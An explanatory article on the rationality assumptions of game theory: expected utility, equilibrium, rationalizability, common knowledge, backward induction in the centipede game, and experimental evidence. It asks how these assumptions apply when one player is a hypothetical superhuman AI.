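# Rationality assumptions in game theory when one player is a superhuman AI

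## What does game theory assume about its players?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what other parties choose. Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann pioneered it in works of 1913 and 1928, and von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general formulation in 1944. Economists, political scientists, biologists and computer scientists now apply it to firms, countries, bees and software agents. Traditionally, though, it has studied very capable players. Bonanno (2015) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's description of "Homo rationalis", who has well-defined goals, pursues them logically and has all the calculating ability needed to do so. If every player has as much ability as the game demands, no player can reason better than another. A superhuman player, one that outperforms humans in all domains, therefore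 fits this description poorly, though how poorly depends on which of several distinct assumptions is being considered.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan that tells a player what to do at every point where she might have to move. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome, and the outcome depends on all the players' strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) has a minimal example, in which Ann and Bob choose at the same time. Each cell gives Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

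| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: down | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann and Bob want the same thing here, and their only difficulty is coordinating on the same outcome. The Prisoner's Dilemma poses a different problem. The police hold two armed robbers but can prove only that they stole the getaway car. If one confesses and the other refuses, the confessor goes free and the partner serves ten years. Each serves five years if both confess and two if both refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* scores freedom as 4, two years as 3, five years as 2 and ten years as 0.

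| | Player II: confess | Player II: refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Player I: confess | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Player I: refuse | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If Player II confesses, Player I gets a payoff of 2 by confessing and 0 by refusing. If Player II refuses, Player I gets 4 by confessing and 3 by refusing. Confessing is better either way, so it strictly dominates refusing, and the same holds for Player II. Both therefore confess and serve five years, although each would have served only two if both had refused. Promising beforehand to refuse doesn't change this, because neither can enforce the promise and each gains by breaking it.

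Payoffs represent everything a player cares about, which need not be money or her own comfort, so a rational player need not be selfish. Bonanno illustrates this with a television show in which two contestants each secretly pick "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000; if only one steals, that contestant gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing; if both steal, neither gets anything. A greedy contestant never does worse by stealing, but splitting can be rational for a fair-minded contestant who ranks the even split above every other outcome. The show is not a game in the technical sense until the contestants' preferences are specified.

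### Preferences and expected utility

The reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma uses only the order of the payoffs. The robbers still confess if the payoffs change from 4, 3, 2 and 0 to 400, 3, 2 and −7. When a player is unsure what will happen, the order is not enough, because she has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found a way to measure strength of preference by asking which gambles a person would accept.

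The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses holidays to illustrate this way of measuring utility. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has the same utility as that lottery. The lottery's expected utility is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, that is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok has utility 3/4. The scale is arbitrary, and with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have utility 4.

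The procedure works only for someone whose preferences hang together, and four axioms state what that means.

- Completeness: for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
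- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes a lottery with some chance of B at least as much as one with the same chance of A, provided that the rest of the two lotteries is identical.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if, for some utility function, she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

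Some of the axioms are easier to defend than others. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Someone who would trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little cash for A ends up with A again but less cash. Independence has a well-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a version with 100 numbered tickets, most people take a guaranteed $2,400 over a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing in both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. Independence implies that they should not switch, because the change is the same in both options. No utility function fits both choices, yet many people see nothing foolish in making them.

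Unlike a lottery, an opponent's move has no stated odds, so a player must assign her own probabilities. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a richer set of axioms yields a probability function as well as a utility function. A player whose choices satisfy these axioms can therefore be treated as having numerical beliefs about anything she is uncertain of, including what another player will do.

### Best responses and equilibrium

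A player's best response is a strategy that gives her the highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies or her beliefs about them. If Ann thinks Bob will go left with probability 0.7, her expected payoff is 0.7 from up and 0.3 from down, so up is her best response. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, that are all best responses to each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to confess. Ann and Bob's game has two obvious equilibria, up with left and down with right, and a third in which each player chooses by tossing a fair coin. Nothing in the payoffs favours up-left over down-right, so however well Ann reasons, she cannot work out from the payoffs alone which way Bob will go.

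In a zero-sum game, such as chess or tic-tac-toe, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both can gain or both can lose, as in the two tables above. This difference greatly affects what a stronger opponent can do to a weaker one.

Players in a repeated game play the same game round after round and can base each move on what happened before. Repetition can allow the two robbers to cooperate. Suppose their payoffs are utilities that can be added across rounds, and let p be the chance, after each round, that another follows. Suppose also that each robber plans to refuse to confess until the other confesses, and to confess in every round after that. Keeping to the plan earns 3 a round, or 3/(1 − p) in expectation. Confessing now earns 4 once and 2 a round from then on, or 4 + 2p/(1 − p) in expectation. Keeping to the plan is at least as good whenever p is 1/2 or more, so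 cooperation is an equilibrium in that case, even among players who care only about their own sentences.

### What a player can guarantee

A player's payoff in equilibrium depends on what the other players do. Her security level, or maximin value, is the highest expected payoff she can guarantee whatever they do. Matching pennies is a simple zero-sum game in which to compute it. Two players each show heads or tails, and the matcher wins 1 from the other if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ.

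If the matcher shows heads with probability p, her expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. She can count on only the smaller of the two. If she always shows heads, it is −1. If she shows heads 60% of the time, it is −0.2, because an opponent who has noticed the habit will show tails. At p = 1/2 both payoffs are 0, and every other p guarantees her less, so her security level is 0.

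This calculation doesn't depend on the opponent's intelligence. Against an equal mixer, the opponent earns exactly 0 on average from heads, tails or any pattern of the two, so a grandmaster, a child and a superhuman machine all break even. The guarantee covers only the average, so anyone can lose a given round, and it fails if the opponent can foresee how the coin will fall. The drawback of mixing equally is that it only breaks even against weak opponents too.

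The result does not depend on the symmetry of the coins. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory, a fugitive must cross one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits, unseen, at one of them. The first bridge is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who cross the second, and cobras kill 20% of those who cross the third. The pursuer can work out any reason the fugitive has for choosing a particular bridge. If the fugitive instead picks at random, with probabilities of about 30% for the safe bridge, 33% for the rocks and 37% for the cobras, he survives about 59.5% of the time wherever the pursuer waits, so no pursuer can lower that figure by reasoning better.

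In general-sum games a player still has a security level, but it can be lower than what both players could get. Ann can guarantee herself 1/2 by tossing a coin, while she and Bob could have had 1 each. In a game like chess, a player may have a secure strategy but no practical way to find it, so superior calculation matters again.

### Four separate assumptions

When game theorists write that players are rational, they may mean any or all of the following.

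1. Consistent preferences: each player ranks outcomes and gambles in a way that satisfies the axioms, so that a utility function represents her choices.
2. Best response to beliefs: each player chooses a strategy that maximizes her expected payoff, given what she believes about the others.
3. Common knowledge of rationality: it is common knowledge that every player chooses a best response to some belief about the others.
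4. Common knowledge of the game: the available moves, the payoffs and the information that each player will have are common knowledge.

How much game theory assumes when it gives players consistent preferences depends on what "utility" means. Since the economist Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, many theorists have used the word for whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more probable. Players then maximize utility by definition, so no observation could refute the claim that they do, though some creature's behaviour might fit no useful utility function. Other theorists take game theory to describe how players actually reason, in which case it can be false of some players, possibly including an advanced AI.

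Having consistent preferences, choosing the best response to one's beliefs, and having correct beliefs are three separate assumptions. A beginner at chess can have perfectly consistent preferences, wanting only to win, and still choose bad moves. A player can also respond perfectly to a false belief. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, she gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0. A driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability 3/4 expects 2.75 from swerving and 3 from driving on, so she drives on. If both drivers hold this belief, each chooses a best response to it, and they collide.

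Some games need no assumption about the other player's mind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each robber confesses whatever he believes about his partner. Other games do need one, as in David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help with the harvest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls them Fiona and Alan. Fiona must decide first whether to help. She refuses because she expects that Alan, once his corn is in, will have nothing to gain by returning the favour. Her reasoning depends on knowing that Alan is rational and knows the payoffs. In longer games of this type, she must also know what Alan knows about her, and so on through further levels of knowledge, which is why theorists assume common knowledge.

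A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. What philosophers call mutual knowledge requires only that everyone knows the fact. Suppose that two guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one face is dirty, and says that he will keep ringing a bell until the dirty guests have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. Each dirty guest then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no dirty face and would have wiped her own at the first ring. At the second ring both wipe. Everyone could already see that at least one face was dirty, but before the announcement neither dirty guest knew that the other knew this, and she needed to know it to make the inference.

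Players can have common knowledge of a game without seeing everything that happens in it. Poker players, for example, hide their cards but share full knowledge of the rules. The economist John Harsanyi showed in the 1960s how to analyse games in which players are unsure of one another's payoffs, by having them assign probabilities to the possibilities. But a player cannot assign a probability to a move she has never conceived of. Eddie Dekel and colleagues showed in 1998 that the standard models of knowledge cannot represent this kind of unawareness.

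### What "superhuman in all domains" would mean

A hypothetical player better than people at everything would have at least four advantages that matter in a game. It could calculate better, and so find best responses in games too large for a person to work through. It could also predict better, and so have more accurate beliefs about what the person will do. According to *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), which treats prediction as central, an AI that could foresee exactly what a human will choose could best-respond in every game, and its ability to outguess the human may depend on its computing power. The AI would also know of more available moves than the human does, so the game would no longer be common knowledge. Finally, speed would let it calculate more per decision and, more valuably, sometimes see the other player's move before choosing its own.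 A player fast enough to do this in matching pennies is no longer playing the same game, because the strategic situation depends on what each player knows when choosing.

"Outperforms" also needs a careful definition, because utilities measure each player's preferences on that player's own scale. The axioms provide no way to compare a payoff of 3 to a human with a payoff of 3 to a machine, so outside zero-sum games, judging who did better requires a separate measure, such as money or territory. Even with such a measure, "outperforms" cannot mean doing better than every human in every game. In matching pennies, a human who chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability will break even on average against any opponent that cannot predict those choices.

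## What follows if everyone knows that everyone is rational?

If rationality is common knowledge, each player can rule out any strategy that isn't a best response to some belief about what the others will do. Everyone knows that everyone will do this, so each player can then rule out more strategies, and so on. In some games this process leaves only a Nash equilibrium, but often it leaves a larger set of strategies. In games where players take turns, theorists disagree about what common knowledge of rationality implies.

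### Ruling strategies out

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the epistemic foundations of game theory, Ann and Bob each choose one of three strategies at the same time.

| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Right always pays Bob 0, while left pays him 3, 1 or 4, so a rational Bob never goes right. Some beliefs would make bottom a rational choice for Ann. If she thought left and right equally likely, she would expect 2 from bottom, 1.5 from top and 1 from middle. But if she knows that Bob is rational, she gives right no chance, and then bottom pays her 0 while top and middle pay at least 1. No more strategies can be eliminated after that, because top is Ann's best response to left, middle is her best response to centre, and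 Bob's best responses mirror hers.

Four outcomes remain, and only top-left and middle-centre are Nash equilibria in which nobody randomizes. Suppose Ann plays top because she expects left, and Bob plays centre because he expects middle. Each gets 1. Ann can defend her choice. She thinks Bob expects top because he believes she expects left, and so on without end. Bob can defend centre in the same way. Neither attributes a mistake to anyone at any level, yet their beliefs are false, and common knowledge of rationality doesn't prevent that.

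*Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) calls a strategy "rationalizable" if a player can justify it with beliefs consistent with everyone being rational, everyone believing that everyone is rational, and so on without end. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) developed the idea independently. Equivalently, a strategy is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of strategies that are never best responses. Later theorists proved that if players are rational and share a common belief in their rationality, they will choose only rationalizable strategies and could choose any of them.

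With two players, a strategy is never a best response if and only if another strategy, or a random mixture of strategies, strictly dominates it. With three or more players, this equivalence can fail unless a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated. Suppose Charles must choose one of three bets on what Ann and Bob do. The first pays 3 if Ann goes up, the second pays 3 if she goes down, and the third pays 2 if Ann goes up and Bob goes left, or Ann goes down and Bob goes right. If Charles assigns probability 1/2 to each of those two combinations, the third bet has an expected payoff of 2 and the others 1.5 each. If he must treat Ann's and Bob's choices as independent, the third bet is never his best choice, even though it is not strictly dominated.

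Rationalizable strategies can even give players higher payoffs than equilibrium. Bernheim constructed a game with four strategies for each player and a single Nash equilibrium, in which both choose their second strategy and get 3. Each player's first and third strategies are also rationalizable, because these strategies form a cycle in which each is the best response to the next. If both players use only their first and third strategies and outguess each other equally often, each can expect 3.5.

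Bernheim concluded that equilibrium rests on a psychological hypothesis about what people expect. The hypothesis is a good one when players have agreed on an equilibrium beforehand, because they will probably keep to it if neither gains by departing alone. It is poor in his variation on a problem from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two natives both go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists both go to the Empire State Building. But a native and a tourist who know each other's habits have no obvious meeting place, however well they reason.

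### What players must know to be in equilibrium

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out what players would have to know for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium. They start with a result that is almost true by definition: if players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Nobody needs to know that anyone else is rational. But it is hard to see how players who choose at the same time could know one another's choices.

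Aumann and Brandenburger therefore turned from choices to conjectures, meaning the probabilities that each player gives to the others' actions. They showed that if two players have mutual knowledge of the payoffs, of their rationality and of their conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, even without common knowledge of any of these. Suppose Bob gives positive probability to Ann going up. He knows her payoffs, what she expects of him, and that she chooses a best response. Going up must therefore be a best response to what she expects. The same goes for every action that either of them thinks possible, so the two conjectures, read as mixed strategies, are best responses to each other.

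With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger do require common knowledge of the conjectures, but still only mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality. The players must also have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs.

One of their examples shows why the common prior matters. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt chooses between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match. Everyone agrees each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but Matt thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4, so he values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. All three players are rational, and their rationality, payoffs and conjectures are common knowledge. Yet this is not an equilibrium, because in equilibrium Rowena and Colin would mix independently, which would make the bet worth 1.5, and Matt should then take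 the 2.

Even when the conditions hold, they guarantee that the players' beliefs form an equilibrium, but not that their actions do. Suppose Ann and Bob get 2 each if they meet at the better of two restaurants, 1 each if they meet at the worse one, and nothing if they miss each other. If each thinks there is a 1/3 chance the other will go to the better one, both expect 2/3 from either choice. Those beliefs form an equilibrium, but Ann may still go to one restaurant and Bob to the other.

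Aumann and Brandenburger admitted that knowing what another player thinks is a strong requirement. In their example of how it might be met, a car buyer knows which statistics on customers' bargaining the salesman has seen, so she knows what he expects of her. They did not want to overstate the importance of this example. For two players with no shared history, the theory can usually conclude only that each will choose a rationalizable strategy.

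### Conclusions taken for assumptions

Some critics object that common knowledge of rationality is itself paradoxical. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, traced several of the supposed paradoxes to the same confusion. The critics treat a conclusion of equilibrium analysis about the players as an assumption that would hold whatever the players did.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two robbers face identical problems, so they will presumably do the same thing. Some philosophers infer that each robber is choosing between both confessing and both refusing, and should therefore refuse. Dekel and Gul agree that the robbers will do the same thing, but only because both will confess. If one robber considers refusing, he is considering a departure from the predicted behaviour, and he has no reason to think that his partner would also depart from it.

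Dekel and Gul deal with Newcomb's problem in the same way. A genie who understands people very well has put $1,000 in one box. He has put $1 million in a second box if he expects the person to take only that box, and nothing if he expects her to take both. Dekel and Gul would take both boxes because the money is already in place, and they accept that a knowledgeable genie would foresee this and leave the second box empty. If they then took only the second box, the genie would be wrong and they would get nothing. The paradox arises only if the genie must be right even about people who depart from his prediction.

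This is a good reply when the other party's choice is already fixed or doesn't depend on one's own, but it doesn't cover a partner who would respond to a change of mind. If Ann believes that Bob can see her choice and will match it, refusing to confess can be rational for her. A machine that can read her strategy might be in Bob's position.

### The centipede game

Dekel and Gul think the same confusion underlies a famous puzzle about games in which players take turns. The confusion is harder to clear up in these games because one player can see the other depart from the prediction and must then decide how to interpret that move.

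The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981. Two players take turns either stopping the game or passing. In the version used here, if player 1 stops at their k-th chance, the payoffs are (2k, 2k−1), with player 1's payoff first. If player 2 stops at their k-th chance, the payoffs are (2k−1, 2k+2). If nobody stops in m moves, they are (m+2, m+1). With six moves, the payoffs are as follows.

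| Move | Who chooses | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 1 | Player 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stop at 2 | Player 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Stop at 3 | Player 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Stop at 4 | Player 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Stop at 5 | Player 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Stop at 6 | Player 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | | 8 | 7 |

Backward induction solves the game from its last move to its first. At move 6, player 2 gets 8 by stopping and 7 by passing, so he stops. At move 5, player 1 gets 6 by stopping and only 5 by passing, because player 2 would then stop, so she stops. The same reasoning leads the player to stop at each earlier move, taking 6 over 5 at move 4, 4 over 3 at moves 3 and 2, and 2 over 1 at move 1. The players end up with 2 and 1, though they could have had 8 and 7.

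The same thing happens for any even m. If m is odd, player 1 has the last move and gains by passing, so the unravelling never starts.

Each step backwards needs one more layer of knowledge. Player 2 stops at move 6 because he is rational. Player 1 stops at move 5 because she knows that he is rational. Player 2 stops at move 4 because he knows that she knows he is rational. By move 1 the argument uses five layers of knowledge, and a longer game would need more. A theorem about superhuman machines uses this game. In experiments, few people stop at the first move, and the reasoning is open to question even for ideal players.

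### A move that no rational player would make

Suppose player 1 passes at the first move. Player 2 had been certain that a rational opponent would stop, so he must now give up one of his assumptions. Perhaps she isn't rational, or perhaps she is rational but doubts that he is. If he decides that she will probably pass again, he should pass too, because stopping at move 2 gives him 4 and stopping at move 4 would give him 6. And if player 1 can foresee this, her pass was not foolish.

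The economist Ken Binmore questioned backward induction on these grounds in 1987, arguing that if someone did leave the path it predicts, rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies afterwards. Philip Reny added that if player 2 knows everything that player 1 uses to conclude that she should stop, he can work out that his own turn will never come. If it does come, he can no longer hold all of that knowledge. Reny concluded that common knowledge of rationality is consistent throughout a game only if the backward-induction path passes through every point in it, which is true only of trivial games.

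The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that common knowledge of rationality is coherent but does not imply backward induction. A three-move game with common interests illustrates his argument. Ann can stop, which gives each player 2, or pass to Bob. Bob can stop, which gives each player 1, or pass back to Ann, who then chooses between 3 each and 0 each. Under backward induction, both players pass and Ann chooses 3 each.

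But suppose it is common knowledge that Ann will stop at once and that Bob would stop if he had the chance. Ann is rational to stop, since she prefers 2 to the 1 that Bob would leave her with. Bob's plan is rational too. If Ann passed, her move would make no sense given his plan, so he might well lose confidence in her rationality. If he then thought she had less than a 1/3 chance of choosing 3 over 0, stopping would be his best response. The players therefore get 2 each instead of 3, even though both are rational at every point, given what they would believe on reaching it, and this is common knowledge before the game starts.

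By contrast, Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality does lead to the backward-induction outcome. His players judge every choice, even those at points they know they will never reach, by what they know at the start. In the game above, Bob would have to choose well assuming that Ann, who is rational, will take the 3 at the end. He would therefore pass, and so would Ann.

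*Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) presents a model in which both Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's result are true. Aumann and Stalnaker both require that if play were to reach a given point, the player there would choose rationally. Aumann holds the player's knowledge fixed when he evaluates this condition, while Stalnaker lets it change in response to the surprise of play reaching that point.

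Aumann's best argument avoids surprises. Aumann (1998) showed in *On the Centipede Game* that player 1 still stops at the first move if it is common knowledge only that players choose rationally at the points they actually reach. Suppose the longest play consistent with this common knowledge ends with player 2 stopping at move 4. Then player 1 passed at move 3, knowing that the game would not go beyond move 4. She therefore knew that player 2 would stop there and that passing would leave her 1 worse off. Passing was irrational, and she did it at a point she actually reached, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out any ending after move 1.

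Another defence requires players to know less. Balkenborg and Winter (1994), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, found that each player needs to know only that players will be rational at later moves, and can believe anything about earlier ones. Player 2 can then see an unexpected pass and still expect rational play from there on. That may be sensible after one such pass, but after three or four it looks stubborn, since he would be ignoring the best evidence he has about how his opponent plays.

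Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "know". In Aumann's proof, anything a player knows must be true. Dekel and Gul prefer to assume common certainty of rationality, meaning that players give it probability 1, because certainty can be mistaken. This weaker assumption first removes any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse, then repeatedly removes strictly dominated strategies. In the six-move centipede, it excludes only the plan of never stopping.

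Player 1 can pass at move 1, for instance, because she thinks player 2 plans to stop only at move 6. He can have that plan because he is certain that she will stop at once, in which case his plan makes no difference, and because he would take her for a habitual passer if she passed instead. Both players are rational, but player 2 is certain of something false. Binmore later conceded, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified under a suitable reinterpretation of "knowledge".

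Aumann seems to be right about what common knowledge of rationality implies in the centipede game, but his critics also seem to be right that the same result isn't guaranteed for actual players, who can be certain of each other's rationality and still be wrong.

### How much doubt it takes

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described the electronic mail game, in which nearly common knowledge is not nearly as good as common knowledge. Two players each choose A or B. Usually they do well if both choose A, but occasionally circumstances change and they do well only if both choose B. In an illustrative version, the right joint choice pays each player 2, a player who chooses B alone loses 3, and everything else pays 0.

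Only player 1 sees which circumstances hold. If they call for B, her computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer. Player 2's computer sends back a confirmation, player 1's computer confirms that, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

If it were common knowledge that circumstances called for B, both players could choose B in equilibrium and get 2 each. Suppose that player 1 chooses A whenever A is called for. If player 2 has received no message, he is almost sure that A is called for, as it usually is, so he chooses A. Now suppose that B is called for, and that player 1's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message was lost, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost. It is slightly more likely, at about 50.3%, that the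 message was lost, because a confirmation can be lost only if the message arrived. If the message was lost, player 2 will choose A. Choosing B therefore gives player 1 an expected payoff of at most −3 × 0.503 + 2 × 0.497, or about −0.5, while A gives her 0, so she chooses A.

Player 2 can reason in the same way when he has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back, and the same argument applies for every larger number of messages. After a hundred messages, both players know that B is called for, each knows that the other knows, and so on through many layers, but in equilibrium they still choose A. Rubinstein considered this paradoxical, since people in that position would surely be tempted to choose B.

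The players lack confidence at each level. However many messages have gone through, each player thinks the other's count is slightly more likely to be the lower of its two possible values. Dekel and Gul point out that the effect of replacing common certainty with something close to it depends on how "close" is defined. Approximate Nash equilibria survive the replacement under a demanding definition from Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, but most standard solutions do not survive it under weaker definitions.

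A little doubt destroys cooperation in the mail game, but in other games it can make cooperation possible. The two robbers in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could cooperate because no round was sure to be the last. If they know the number of rounds in advance, backward induction implies that they will confess every time. They will confess in the last round whatever happens, so they have nothing to lose by confessing in the one before, and so on back to the start.

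David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson asked in 1982 what happens if Player II thinks there is a small probability that Player I is a "tit-for-tat" player, who refuses to confess in the first round and then copies her partner's previous move. Suppose that this probability is 1%, that the payoffs are the 4, 3, 2 and 0 used earlier, and that a rational Player I would confess in every round. Player II could refuse until his partner confesses, and confess from then on. Compared with always confessing, this loses him 2 against a rational partner, but over N rounds against tit-for-tat it gains him N − 2, because he gets 3N instead of 2N + 2. The 1% chance of gaining N − 2 outweighs the 99% chance of losing 2 once N is more than 200, so in a game that long, confessing every time is no longer an equilibrium.

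Player I's incentives also change. If Player II is willing to refuse, a rational Player I does better by imitating tit-for-tat, because her first confession would reveal that she is rational and end cooperation. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player confesses has an upper limit that does not grow with the length of the game. In a long game, the robbers therefore cooperate in most rounds, even if both are perfectly rational.

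### Players who cannot check each other's reasoning

A fact is common knowledge only if both players know it. If a person doesn't know whether a machine is rational in the theory's sense, the machine's rationality is not common knowledge, however much the machine knows about her. The machine's superior reasoning can take her doubt into account, but it cannot create common knowledge by itself.

In the centipede game, that doubt need not be extreme. At any move before the last, a player who passes loses 1 if the other stops next, and gains 2 if the other passes and she then stops. She should therefore pass whenever she thinks the probability that the other will pass next is above 1/3. Suppose the person is player 1 and thinks the machine is equally likely to pass or stop at each of its moves. She will then pass at moves 1, 3 and 5. A machine that can foresee this does best to pass at moves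 2 and 4 and stop at move 6, where it gets 8 and she gets 5. Backward induction would have given her 2 and the machine 1. The machine has chosen a best response throughout, and so has she, given what she believed.

The conditions for equilibrium are just as hard to meet. Aumann and Brandenburger require each of two players to know what the other expects. A machine might have a good idea of what a person expects it to do, but the person has no comparable insight into what the machine expects. Unless an agreement, convention or record of past play provides that insight, there is no general reason to predict that the two will be in equilibrium.

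Short arguments are less sensitive than long ones to small doubts about a player's rationality. In the 3×3 game above, Ann drops her bottom row because she thinks Bob won't go right, and bottom becomes a best response only if she gives right a probability of at least 4/11. A small doubt about Bob's reasoning would not raise the probability that high. If Bob were a highly capable machine, she would have even less reason to expect a blunder, but she might be much less sure that the table showed his real payoffs.

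## How closely do people fit these assumptions?

When people play an unfamiliar game for the first time, they usually reason about one another for only a step or two, far short of what common knowledge of rationality would allow. Many of their choices are still good, because the other players stop reasoning early too. Practice brings play closer to equilibrium in some games, though not necessarily because players reason more deeply.

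### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and nobody gains by guessing higher than that. If everyone knows this, the target can't exceed 44.4, and each further step of reasoning lowers the limit by another third. The limit falls below 1 after twelve steps, and only 0 remains if the steps continue indefinitely. Everyone choosing 0 is also the only Nash equilibrium.

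Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people, who played four rounds each. After every round she wrote all the guesses, the average and the target on a blackboard. The winner of each round got 20 German marks, about $13. Four groups, 67 people in all, aimed for two-thirds of the average, and other groups aimed for half or four-thirds of it.

In the first round, the two-thirds groups guessed 36.73 on average. Nobody guessed 0, and 10% guessed above 67, even though two-thirds of the average can't be higher than that. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22. Someone who expects random guesses expects an average of 50 and should guess 33, and someone who expects others to think that way should guess 22. At most 10% of guesses reflected three or more steps of this reasoning. Larger groups guess similarly. When the Danish newspaper *Politiken*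 ran the game in 2005, with 19,196 entrants and a prize of 5,000 kroner, the average guess was about 33.

Guesses fell steadily with repetition. These are the average guesses in Nagel's four two-thirds groups:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 39.7 | 28.6 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| Group 2 | 37.7 | 20.2 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Group 3 | 32.9 | 20.3 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Group 4 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 16.7 | 8.7 |

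Nagel found no sign that players learned to think more steps ahead over the rounds. The most common depth was two steps in every round, counting from the previous round's average instead of 50. A simpler rule fitted 73% of the changes players made after failing to win. Players whose guess had been too high a fraction of the previous average chose a lower fraction next time, and those whose guess had been too low a fraction chose a higher one. A group can approach 0 this way without anyone working out that 0 is the equilibrium.

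### Passing in the centipede game

Backward induction implies that player 1 stops the centipede game at her first move. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), McKelvey and Palfrey had people play four-move and six-move versions in which each pass doubles the money. Of 662 games, 37 ended at the first move and 23 ran to the end. The rest ended in between, mostly at middle or late moves. Eva Krockow, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford found similar partial cooperation in the experiments they reviewed in 2016.

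Doubling makes passing more attractive than in the version described earlier. Later experiments with chess players used these payoffs in the six-move game.

| Move | Who chooses | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 1 | Player 1 | $4 | $1 |
| Stop at 2 | Player 2 | $2 | $8 |
| Stop at 3 | Player 1 | $16 | $4 |
| Stop at 4 | Player 2 | $8 | $32 |
| Stop at 5 | Player 1 | $64 | $16 |
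| Stop at 6 | Player 2 | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

If player 1 passes at move 1, she gets $2 if player 2 stops next. If he passes too, she can get $16 by stopping at her next move. Passing is therefore better on average than stopping immediately for $4 whenever the chance that he will pass is above 1/7. The same threshold applies at every move except the last.

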